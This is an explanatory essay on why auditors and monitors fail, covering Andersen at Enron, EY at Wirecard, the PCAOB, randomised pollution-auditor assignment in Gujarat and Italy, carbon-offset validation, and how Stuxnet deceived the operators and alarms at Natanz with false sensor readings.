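The Raptors were four entities that Enron set up in 2000 to hedge against a fall in the value of its investments. LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, put $30 million into each one to establish its independence. According to the Levin Center, Enron let LJM2 take the $30 million back six months later, along with a $10 million fee for each Raptor, so the supposedly independent investor no longer had any money at risk.

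A real hedge moves a loss to someone else. If an Enron investment fell from $100 million to $40 million, a Raptor owed Enron the $60 million difference, but most of what it had to pay with was Enron's own shares and contracts to receive more of them, so Enron was paying itself. If Enron's shares fell at the same time as its investments, as happened in 2001, the Raptor could not pay. By then Enron had used the Raptors to keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its accounts.

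### What Arthur Andersen knew

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron and also advised it on how to account for these deals. For 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Powers Report found that Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's LJM partnerships alone.

In February 1999, Andersen's auditors told the audit committee of Enron's board that many of the company's accounting practices pushed the limits. A Senate subcommittee later concluded that the board had known about the high-risk accounting and allowed it, according to the Levin Center. Andersen did not tell investors about its concerns, and issued the same unqualified opinion that a company with cautious accounts would have received.

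Some of Andersen's own specialists objected. Carl Bass belonged to its Professional Standards Group, which advised partners on difficult accounting questions. By late 2000 two of the four Raptors owed Enron more than they could pay, and Enron proposed to count the assets of all four together so that the stronger ones could cover the weaker. Bass and his colleagues thought the rules did not permit this. The Houston partners who ran the Enron audit allowed it anyway and recorded in their files that the specialists had agreed. In March 2001, after Enron complained about Bass, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

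On 5 February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. A memo written the next day describes their worries about Enron's aggressive deals and Fastow's conflicts of interest. They decided to keep Enron because they believed they had the right people and procedures to manage the risk. On 23 February, Andersen signed an unqualified opinion on Enron's accounts for 2000.

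The memo became notorious because it mentioned that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year. Morrison (2004), in *Rush to judgment*, argues that reporters quoted this out of context. The partners were discussing whether the fees would make Andersen look dependent on Enron, and concluded that the kind of work mattered, not the amount. She also points out that the memo's follow-up list included the question of why Fastow had not chosen Andersen to audit LJM. Her reading of the fee passage is fair, but the memo still shows that the partners had identified the main danger before they gave the all-clear.

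In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, warned its chairman that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She also called a former colleague at Andersen, who passed her concerns on to the audit team. In October Enron announced a large loss and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, which is the company's assets minus its debts. In November it restated its accounts back to 1997, reducing its reported profits by more than half a billion dollars. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

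Andersen had known about some of the errors for years. Its auditors had proposed $51 million of corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts, but let Enron leave them out as immaterial. The corrections would have removed nearly half of Enron's reported profit of $105 million for that year. Investors would have wanted to know that, although Morrison treats the omission as a matter of timing, since Enron made the corrections a year later, and notes that a few million dollars mean little to a company worth billions.

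### The shredded documents and the Supreme Court

In October 2001, as the SEC began asking Enron questions, an Andersen lawyer reminded the audit team of the firm's policy on which documents to keep. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, told his staff to follow the policy, and they shredded paper and deleted emails in large quantities. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

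The Justice Department indicted Andersen as a firm for obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. A convicted firm could not audit public companies, and Andersen stopped auditing them at the end of August. The Levin Center says about 28,000 people lost their jobs. Morrison, who counts Andersen's staff worldwide, says the collapse upended the lives of 85,000 people.

In 2005, when Andersen no longer had an audit business, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned its conviction. The law made it a crime to corruptly persuade others to withhold or destroy documents, and the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The Court held that the instructions required too little awareness of wrongdoing. It did not find that Andersen was innocent, and it had no reason to consider the quality of the Enron audits.

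### Morrison's case for Andersen

Morrison began her career at Andersen, and her husband is a retired Andersen partner. She mainly argues that people at Enron and its banks deceived the auditors. Andersen did not audit Chewco or the LJM partnerships; the rival firm KPMG audited LJM. Thomas Bauer, an Andersen partner, asked Enron for documents about how Chewco was set up. An Enron employee told him that Enron did not have them and could not get them, because Chewco was an independent company. Enron did give Andersen a loan agreement that met the accounting rules. But the people who signed it also signed a side agreement the same day that reversed its terms, and Andersen did not see the side agreement until 2 November 2001.

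In other deals, banks disguised loans to Enron as trades. The Levin Center puts the debt hidden this way at $8 billion. Morrison says Andersen asked Enron's trading partners to confirm their independence and received letters containing lies. She concludes that no audit could have uncovered a fraud in which the client, its banks and their shell companies all lied.

Several of these people relied on each other's assurances. Andersen trusted the letters from outside parties. Enron's directors were reassured by Fastow's promise that Andersen would oversee the deals. When Merrill Lynch asked to speak to Andersen about the accounting for one set of trades, Enron's chief accountant refused. He then gave Merrill a letter vouching himself that Andersen had approved, and the bank went ahead. Each of them thought someone else had done the checking, and most of what they knew about one another came through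 Enron.

Morrison's defence of Andersen is strong on Chewco, though incomplete. Enron had guaranteed most of Chewco's borrowing, so it was odd that Enron could not obtain Chewco's papers, and Andersen could have withheld its opinion until it saw them. The defence does not cover the Raptors. Andersen knew that Fastow ran LJM2 and that the Raptors' assets were mainly Enron shares, and it had helped design the accounting. Morrison herself reports that Andersen accepted responsibility for a separate error involving an entity that had never had enough outside equity. The error was about $100 million, a fifth of the restatement by her estimate.

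She also argues that earlier discovery would not have prevented the losses. Enron had made bad investments with borrowed money, and a shareholder who sold in time would only have passed the loss to a buyer. That is true of existing shares, but accurate accounts would have let lenders stop lending sooner. They would also have given Enron's employees a clear reason to diversify while there was still time. The employees had put about 63 percent of their retirement plan's assets into Enron stock.

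Her complaint about the punishment is more persuasive. The Justice Department prosecuted a partnership with thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron, and they lost their jobs because of a verdict that was later overturned. The prosecution also left companies with four large audit firms instead of five, which made any later threat to close one less believable.

### Why Andersen risked its reputation for one client

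An auditor is a gatekeeper, like a rating agency. The usual theory is that a gatekeeper with many clients will be honest with all of them, because no single client's fee is worth losing its reputation. Andersen audited about 2,300 public companies and took in about $9.3 billion in 2001. Enron's fees of $52 million were 0.56 percent of that. If being caught would cost the firm a year's revenue, helping Enron for a year made financial sense only if the chance of being caught was below 0.56 percent.

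Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, argues that the theory fails when the expected cost of going along with a client's misconduct falls and the benefit rises, and that both happened in the 1990s. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that investors could not sue those who merely aided a securities fraud, and the following year Congress made it harder to sue auditors. Andersen's payments in 2001 show what a failed audit normally cost: $110 million to settle claims by shareholders of Sunbeam, an appliance maker, and a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company. If exposure over Enron would cost only as much as Sunbeam had, keeping the $52 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure was below 47 percent. Using profit instead of revenue would measure the temptation better and lower both percentages, but the contrast between them would remain.

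Weaker auditor liability is consistent with companies correcting their past accounts much more often in the late 1990s. But it cannot explain why Andersen and Enron ended so badly, because the other large audit firms worked under the same laws.

Auditors had more to gain from keeping clients happy as accounting firms sold their audit clients more consulting. An unhappy client can cut the consulting work, which attracts less attention than changing auditors. Morrison objects that Enron paid Andersen nothing in 2000 for designing financial computer systems, the kind of consulting that most concerned critics. Of the $27 million, $4 million went to Accenture, which had already separated from Andersen, and the rest was mostly for tax work, acquisitions and other audits. Her breakdown weakens the claim that consulting in particular corrupted the audit, but it does little to show that Andersen was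 independent, because Andersen would also have lost its audit fee if Enron left. The rating agencies had the same conflict of interest with the clients who paid them, even though they had little consulting income.

Coffee also considers the stock market bubble. While prices are rising, investors pay little attention to gatekeepers, and a cautious auditor only annoys its clients. Enron's shares reached $90 in August 2000, and few shareholders wanted to hear about Chewco. The bubble explains investors' lack of curiosity better than it explains Andersen's conduct, since the partners who met in February 2001 were worried and still signed.

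The theory also treats Andersen as one decision-maker. Enron provided about half a percent of the firm's revenue but nearly all of Duncan's work, so losing Enron would have hurt him far more than the average partner, while the whole firm shared the risk to its reputation. Andersen let partners in his position overrule the specialists, who had no Enron fees to protect. This explanation fits what happened to Bass better than any of the others.

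Andersen's clients may also have cared less about its reputation than the theory assumes. Morrison says Andersen still had 98 percent of its clients when the Justice Department indicted it, a little over three months after Enron filed for bankruptcy. She takes this as a sign that they respected its work. But the companies that hire an auditor are not the investors who rely on it, and some of Andersen's clients may not have wanted a stricter auditor.

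### How EY accepted cash that did not exist

Wirecard processed card payments for online shops. At its height, investors valued it above Deutsche Bank, according to eNCA's *Huge Wirecard fraud trial opens in Germany*. Wirecard said that in countries where it had no licence, mostly in Asia, partner firms handled the payments and owed it a commission. The commissions supposedly went into bank accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard. This business supplied nearly all of the group's reported profit.

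Every recorded sale must appear in the accounts as cash or as a debt that a customer owes, so invented sales leave a trail. As Wirecard reported more false profits, its imaginary bank balance had to grow. By the end of 2019 it stood at €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets. Anyone who could get an honest answer from the bank could have exposed the fraud.

Auditors normally confirm a bank balance by writing to the bank themselves and having it reply directly to them, so that the client never handles the answer. EY, one of the largest accounting firms, gave Wirecard unqualified opinions for a decade. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three of those years EY had not asked OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held Wirecard's money, to confirm the balance, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. EY read this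 evidence accurately, but it came through the people EY was supposed to be checking.

EY described the Wirecard fraud as elaborate and said that even a thorough audit may not uncover collusion. Morrison makes a similar argument about Enron. The argument is weaker for Wirecard, because Enron's auditors asked outsiders directly and some of them lied, whereas OCBC would have had no reason to lie. Martin Wambach, an accountant who investigated the audits for the German parliament in 2021, found that EY had missed signs of fraud and had taken executives' word on important questions.

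Wirecard is another test of Coffee's explanations. European rules had restricted and capped consulting for audit clients since 2016, so consulting income is an unlikely cause. Weak liability fits better, because German law limited the damages an auditor owed for a negligent audit of a listed company to €4 million. Parliament raised the limit to €16 million in 2021 and removed it for gross negligence.

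### How the German regulator treated Wirecard's critics

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. They profit when a company turns out to be worse than people thought so, unlike the company's own auditor, they have a financial reason to look for fraud, and also to exaggerate it. Several had been questioning Wirecard's accounts for years, and in January 2019 the Financial Times began publishing evidence from inside the company of forged contracts in its Singapore office.

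BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, suspected Wirecard's critics of manipulating the share price. In February 2019 it banned new short sales of Wirecard shares for two months, its first such ban for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two Financial Times journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

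BaFin had some grounds for suspecting short sellers, because they had attacked Wirecard before and prosecutors had punished one of them. But it investigated the critics more vigorously than their allegations. It passed the accounting questions to a private enforcement panel, which assigned the case mainly to one person. BaFin had not checked Wirecard's accounts or declared them sound, yet many investors took its ban on short selling as a sign that it believed the company. This gave them a second assurance, based on even less evidence than EY's.

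### What KPMG did differently

In October 2019, after another Financial Times report, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to carry out a special audit. The Irish Times' *Braun tells German court he had no knowledge of fraud* (2023) reports that lawyers for Markus Braun, Wirecard's chief executive, said in his defence that he had started the audit that brought the company down.

KPMG had a narrower task than EY, which had to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole. KPMG examined specific allegations. For the partner business, it tried to trace the money from customers' payments to the trustee's accounts. It asked for original bank documents and would not accept the trustee's letters in their place. The partner firms did not provide the transaction data it needed, and the former trustee did not cooperate.

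In its report of April 2020, KPMG said that it could not confirm that about €1 billion of cash in the trustee's accounts existed, or that the partner business had produced the revenue Wirecard claimed. KPMG specified which evidence was missing, which an ordinary unqualified opinion does not do, but it did not call Wirecard a fraud. Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no proof of falsified accounts, which was literally true and could have been taken as an all-clear. Investors read the report differently, and the shares fell by about a quarter that day.

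EY was then auditing the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard now said that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. EY checked directly with the banks' head offices, which exposed what ten years of audits had missed. Both banks replied that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were false. EY refused to sign, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within a week of its announcement.

### The sanctions and the trials

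In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks. The regulator also fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. EY kept its existing clients. The penalty was very mild compared with Andersen's fate, and a large firm could treat such a fine as a minor expense.

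Investors have had little success so far. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that claims against EY could not be part of the model proceeding, a kind of test case meant to settle questions common to thousands of suits (Schebitz, *Wirecard*, 2026). The court did not decide whether EY owes investors anything. Their lawyers welcomed the ruling because they can now try to restart individual suits that courts had put on hold (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026). About 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing from the wider case, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026). In September 2024 a Munich court ordered former board members to pay €140 million in damages (Baker McKenzie, *Wirecard board members liable for EUR 140 million*, 2025), a small part of what investors lost.

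The criminal trial of Braun and two other former managers began in Munich in December 2022. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after about 300 days of hearings, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*. Braun has been in custody for almost six and a half years. He denies any part in the fraud and blames Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who fled in 2020. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the judges called Braun's claim to be a victim baseless. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confessed, but the company's former chief accountant denies involvement.

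### Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit oversight board

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, eight months after Enron's restatement. The Act bars auditors from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, though they may still do tax work. It requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, so that no one spends a career on one client as Duncan might have. A committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, now hires the auditor. Chief executives must personally certify the accounts. The Act also made it illegal to mislead an auditor, a change Andersen's chief executive had urged. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring twenty years in prison. Accounting rule-makers separately replaced the 3 percent test in 2003 with one based on who would bear most of an entity's losses.

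Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors. No American regulator assigns auditors to companies at random, an arrangement researchers tried with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

The Act also ended the profession's self-regulation. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which, under the SEC's supervision, inspects audit firms, writes auditing standards and can punish violations. Its inspectors review some of a firm's audits to check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinions. In the 2024 inspections, the auditors had too little evidence in 39 percent of the audits reviewed, down from 46 percent a year earlier. At the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26 to 20 percent.

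The accounts may well have been correct in most of these cases, so these figures are not miss rates. The share across all audits is probably also lower, because inspectors deliberately pick difficult ones. But these opinions are still false assurances, because investors are relying on work that nobody did. They are still common more than twenty years after Enron, at one in five of the largest firms' inspected audits.

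Inspections work only if firms cannot predict them. KPMG's inspection results had been getting worse when, between 2015 and 2017, people at the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, some from former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired. They used the lists to review and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. This would have made KPMG's audits look better without improving the audits that were not on the lists. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, and several people involved faced criminal charges.

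The board's position has become less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The provision did not become law because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the SEC's request, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three new members. Supporters of a merger say it would remove duplication. Opponents doubt that the SEC would keep up the inspections, which need hundreds of specialised staff and produce little that investors notice while companies are doing well.

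## An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

A two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, one of India's most industrialised states, tested what happens when clients no longer choose and pay their auditors. Four economists, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, ran it with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. The researchers chose at random which factories kept the old arrangement, so they could compare the two systems directly. The histories of Enron and the rating agencies offer no such comparison, so they can only suggest that the client-pays model corrupts assessors.

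### The old audit system

Since 1996, the state's High Court has required factories likely to pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a private audit firm and negotiated the price. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the board.

The scheme already had safeguards much like those Congress imposed on company auditors after Enron. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, says in its summary *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* that auditors needed accreditation, could in principle lose it for inaccurate work, and could not sell consulting to the factories they audited. An audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues point out in *Making environmental audits honest*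 that none of these safeguards dealt with the court's chief justice's concern that auditors would be loyal to the factories that paid them.

Few people believed the reports. 3ie, which supported the trial, found that the board, the factories, the auditors and civil society groups all thought the scheme was not working. But distrust alone did not help the board much, because it still did not know which factories were over the limit.

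### How the trial worked

The trial covered 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported.

Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the new auditors' readings. They visited each factory soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants with the same technology and procedures. Auditors knew that a back-check might come but not when. In the second year they also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

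Back-checkers visited factories in the old system too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. A year after the new system began, they measured pollution at every factory in the trial, covering six water pollutants and three air pollutants.

### What the back-checks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the legal limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot and dust). The true figure was 59 percent, according to MIT's account of the trial, *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013). Even if every factory they reported was really over the limit, the auditors missed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88 percent.

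A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a factory complied. Out of every 100 factories, 93 got a clean report, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. Reading a clean report should have lowered the board's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59 percent to about 56 percent.

Almost 75 percent of the old audits reported particulate levels just below the limit, compared with 19 percent under the new system. Careless measurement could not easily produce such a cluster below the limit, since it would give readings that were too high as well as too low. A figure just under the limit lets the factory pass and looks more believable than a very low one.

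Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of the old audits wrongly reported that emissions were within legal limits. The new system cut such reports by about 80 percent, which would bring them to roughly 6 percent of audits. By the end of the trial, the new auditors' readings were on average statistically indistinguishable from those of the back-checks.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the factories' emissions then fell by 28 percent, and that the worst polluters accounted for the drop. Most of the reduction was in water pollutants, which the board treated as a priority. Air pollutants such as particulates, where the false reports had been so glaring, fell less. According to Pande, emissions fell because cleaning up had become cheaper for some of the worst offenders than persuading an auditor to lie. The board also used the new reports to enforce the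 law. If it had ignored them, the factories would have had little reason to change.

### Why incompetence was not the main cause

Many audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more accurately on the factories in the new system, so they evidently had the equipment and skill to measure pollution correctly. Comparing the same firms across both groups also rules out the possibility that reports under the old system were less accurate only because factories had picked the worst auditors.

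The trial shows more deliberate falsehood than the evidence on issuer-paid credit ratings does. Rating analysts had to guess about house prices, but an auditor measuring emissions in a chimney has much less to interpret. Unconscious bias might turn a borderline reading into a pass, but it poorly explains why auditors passed nearly nine in ten violators.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites the result to argue that companies should not select or directly pay the auditors of their AI systems.

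### Which of the changes mattered

The factories in the new system got random assignment, central payment, a fixed fee and back-checks all at once, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed, though each could have helped in a different way. Random assignment prevents auditors from winning repeat business by being lenient, but it does not stop a factory from offering a bribe during the visit. Back-checks make it risky to accept one. An auditor who falsified ten readings, with a 20 percent chance of a back-check on each, would have only an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of escaping every check. The fixed fee may have helped because a factory can no longer bargain the price down below the cost of proper fieldwork.

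The researchers had some evidence on the individual effects of the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. They compared audits from before and after the bonus began, and compared auditors who had already faced different numbers of back-checks. J-PAL reports that bonuses and back-checks each seemed to improve accuracy. The evidence on bonuses is weaker than the main result, because auditors in their second year had also had more time to get used to the new system.

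A reform in Italy made it possible to test random assignment without the other changes made in Gujarat. Italian towns must have professional auditors review their accounts, and they used to choose those auditors themselves. Under the reform, passed in 2011, officials have drawn the names by lot since December 2012. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ran out, so researchers could compare towns that had switched with those that had not yet done so.

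Before the lottery, 57 percent of auditors were reappointed for a second term, 31 percent lived in the town they audited and 7 percent shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards each figure was about 1 percent or less. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax from people who had been avoiding it, without raising the tax rate. The effect was larger where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could have hoped for a second, as one would expect if the wish for reappointment had been making auditors lenient.

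Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell and signs of financial distress increased. They conclude that independent auditors made the towns report their finances more honestly. They support this with Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in naturally occurring figures. Invented figures tend to depart from it. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy matched the law more closely, but there was no such change nationwide.

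Both papers conclude from the towns' finances that the lottery made auditors more independent, even though the finances improved in one study and got worse in the other. Because this explanation would fit either result, the surplus figures alone don't support it well. Some of the disagreement may come from the studies' different comparison groups, since Barone and colleagues included towns in regions with special autonomy that Vannutelli left out as unsuitable. A back-check would resolve more of the disagreement, but neither Italian study had an independent measurement of a town's true finances, whereas the researchers in Gujarat knew how much pollution each factory emitted. The collapse in reappointments is solid evidence that the lottery cut personal ties, but the lottery's effect on honesty is less certain.

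Random assignment also has a drawback. A town or company that chooses its own auditor may choose a friend, but it may also choose someone who understands its accounts. Vannutelli found larger improvements where auditors had more expertise, and suggests there may be a trade-off between an auditor's independence and expertise.

### Where a second measurement is hard to get

The Gujarat remedy depended on measurements that were easy to repeat. A second team could test the same chimney a few days later and get a similar reading. Violations were also common, so a small sample of back-checks found many false reports. If only one reading in 1,000 concealed a violation, back-checking 20 percent of readings would catch an average of one false all-clear for every 5,000 readings taken.

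Greenstone accepts that company accounts in the United States differ from pollution reports in Gujarat, but he says both markets are flawed because the audited firm pays the auditor. An auditor may need years to understand a large company, which is an argument for keeping the same one. As a compromise, the economist Andrew Metrick suggests randomly assigning each company an auditor for, say, five years. That would keep some of the accumulated knowledge and remove the auditor's hope of reappointment, but it would not add back-checks.

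The problem is much harder when nobody can take a second reading, as with carbon offsets. A company buys an offset to pay for someone else's cut in emissions, such as protecting a forest that loggers would otherwise have cleared. The project's developer hires and pays an auditor to validate it. Satellites can show whether the forest is still standing, but the benefit depends on what would have happened without the project, which no instrument can measure.

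Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, argue that most of the carbon offset projects that have been closely studied greatly exaggerated their benefits. They examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to be overstated, all registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64 percent of the Verra-approved auditors still active at the end of 2024 had validated at least one of these projects. Giles told Mongabay (2025), in *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds*, that auditors may unconsciously read the evidence in a client's favour.

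The 64 percent figure makes it hard to blame a few rogue firms. It does not show that client payment caused the errors, because clients paid every auditor in the sample, and a firm that validates hundreds of projects could approve a bad one by honest mistake. REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reports Verra's objection that the criticism relied on studies that "appear to have worked backward from a predetermined conclusion". The case against offset auditors therefore relies on the Gujarat experiment for causal evidence and on the offset studies for evidence that something has gone wrong.

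### Whether the reform lasted

The board made random assignment permanent. Since March 2015, software has matched auditors to factories across the state, so neither the auditors nor the board's staff can influence the choice. Factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work, and describes these changes as part of what the trial tested. Random assignment was still in use in 2020, when the board announced that it would allot that year's auditors "through randomization", according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

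It is less clear whether the audits stayed accurate. India's national auditor examined reports on 26 large industrial units, covering 2017 to 2019, for a review it completed in May 2022. CAG of India's *Other important issues* describes mismatches between the pollution figures in the audit reports and those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports estimated a factory's total air emissions, and five of those got the calculation wrong. The board had not challenged the auditors over the missing estimates, and it did not publish the reports. These are signs of poor work and weak supervision, but they do not show that auditors had gone back to favouring factories, because the review does not give the direction of the mismatches and the national auditor did not repeat the trial's back-checks.

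The board also had less capacity to check anyone. Between the financial years 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by a quarter, so annual samples per permit fell from about two to fewer than one. In 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the board's posts. A lottery takes little work to run once the software exists, but back-checks need trained people every year, so an understaffed regulator can keep the lottery while the checks become rare.

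In August 2025 the national government adopted random assignment for environmental audits across India. The rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), bar auditors from having family or financial ties to the projects they audit. They leave the fees to later guidelines and do not require back-checks or pay tied to accuracy. Under the rules, an auditor's duties include audits assigned by a project's owner, but the rules do not explain how this fits with random assignment.

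The national scheme has been slow to start. The ministry put the National Productivity Council, a government body, in charge of it in March 2026, and in late May the council was still telling auditors that application forms would be available soon. It is too early to judge whether random assignment without the other measures tested in Gujarat will produce honest reports nationally.

Gujarat has installed sensors that send the board live readings of particulates from factory chimneys. Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, with Anant Sudarshan, used them in a later trial in Surat, where a randomly chosen half of 344 factories had to trade permits for their emissions. Those factories emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the rest, according to J-PAL. Both halves had the sensors, so the trial measured the effect of trading, not of replacing auditors with instruments. Using sensors avoids the risk that an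 auditor will misreport to keep a fee, but they sit on factory premises, so a regulator that relies on them still needs an independent way to check the readings.

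## Stuxnet and the false sensor readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and hid the attack by falsifying what the plant's control system reported. A sensor is not subject to pressure from clients, but the people who rely on it usually see only what a computer passes on, and at Natanz the attackers controlled that computer.

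### What the operators could see

The plant enriched uranium by feeding uranium hexafluoride gas through thousands of IR-1 centrifuges, whose rotors normally spin at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. Engineers linked the centrifuges in cascades of 164, in which each stage passed slightly richer gas to the next. Industrial computers called controllers read the sensors and operated the valves and motors.

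The operators could not see the gas pressure inside the pipes, so they relied on screens in a control room. One screen showed each centrifuge as a green dot if it was running and a grey dot if the protection system had shut it off. That system closed a centrifuge's valves when a sensor detected dangerous vibration, and it opened an exhaust valve when pressure in a stage rose too high. Normal figures on the screens and no alarms indicated to the operators that all was well.

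### From the first version to the discovery in 2010

According to the security company Symantec, Stuxnet was in development by November 2005 and in use by November 2007. In 2007 someone submitted a sample to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

A new version that appeared in June 2009 could spread by itself through local networks and USB sticks, which mattered because the control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which the attackers targeted in several waves between June 2009 and May 2010. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-systems consultant Ralph Langner (2013) argues that contractors unknowingly carried the software into the plant on their laptops and USB sticks. He treats Stuxnet as an American government operation, and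 cites a 2012 New York Times report in which senior officials described the operation.

VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. In August, Symantec reported that Stuxnet could alter industrial controllers and hide the changes. By late September it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November that a software attack had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

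### How the valve attack fooled the screens and the alarms

The earlier version of Stuxnet closed valves so that gas kept flowing into part of a cascade but could not get out, which raised the pressure. According to Langner, the malicious code first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop during the attack. The plant's control program kept running on the recorded values, so it detected no problem, and the malicious code blocked any commands from the control program. Symantec also found that the code replayed normal values and stopped operators from changing the valve settings during an attack.

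The operator's screen and the automatic alarm both took their figures from the infected controller, so they were not independent checks. Once those figures were false, the operator and the alarm would miss every dangerous rise in pressure, however attentive the operator was and however well the alarm worked. More alarms fed by the same controller would have failed for the same reason. Wirecard's auditors were in a similar position when they accurately read false bank evidence.

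Some of the plant's protection did not depend on that program. Each stage had its own small pressure controller that could open the exhaust valve. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malicious code changed the calibration of these devices so that they treated any pressure as normal. They were separate equipment, but the infected controller could reconfigure them, so they were not an independent check either.

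Symantec thought another set of valves separated the stages, whereas the Langner Group thinks most of them relieved excess pressure. Both describe the same basic deception.

### How the speed attack stayed hidden

The 2009 version attacked the motors instead. It raised the rotors' speed by about a third for fifteen minutes, and about a month later it slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Both changes stressed the rotors.

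According to Langner, the code in this attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that read them would have kept showing the last normal values. Rotor speed hardly varies in ordinary operation, so a frozen figure would look right. Pressure varies more, and a frozen pressure reading might have attracted attention. Most accounts of Stuxnet describe this attack as a replay too, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

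Symantec also found that the code halted the normal program, but suggests this was to stop the program from interfering with the attack. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that the code also switched off warnings in the frequency converters, the devices that set the motors' speed. These findings are compatible, and the disagreement is mainly about whether "replay" is the right word.

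Langner could not find a screen for rotor speed in footage of the control rooms, so the operators may not have watched the speed at all. In that case they depended on the warnings, and a disabled warning is as silent as a working one that has detected no problem. Israeli leaders made a related mistake in 1973, when they felt reassured because they wrongly believed a listening system was on.

### How many centrifuges broke

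The best-known estimate of the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, based it on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. The number of installed centrifuges had risen to 8,692 by November 2009. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. The researchers concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, which implied that these had broken.

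Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. For 8,692 machines, that is about 870 a year, or 220 in three months. A loss of 1,000 within a few months was therefore far above the usual rate.

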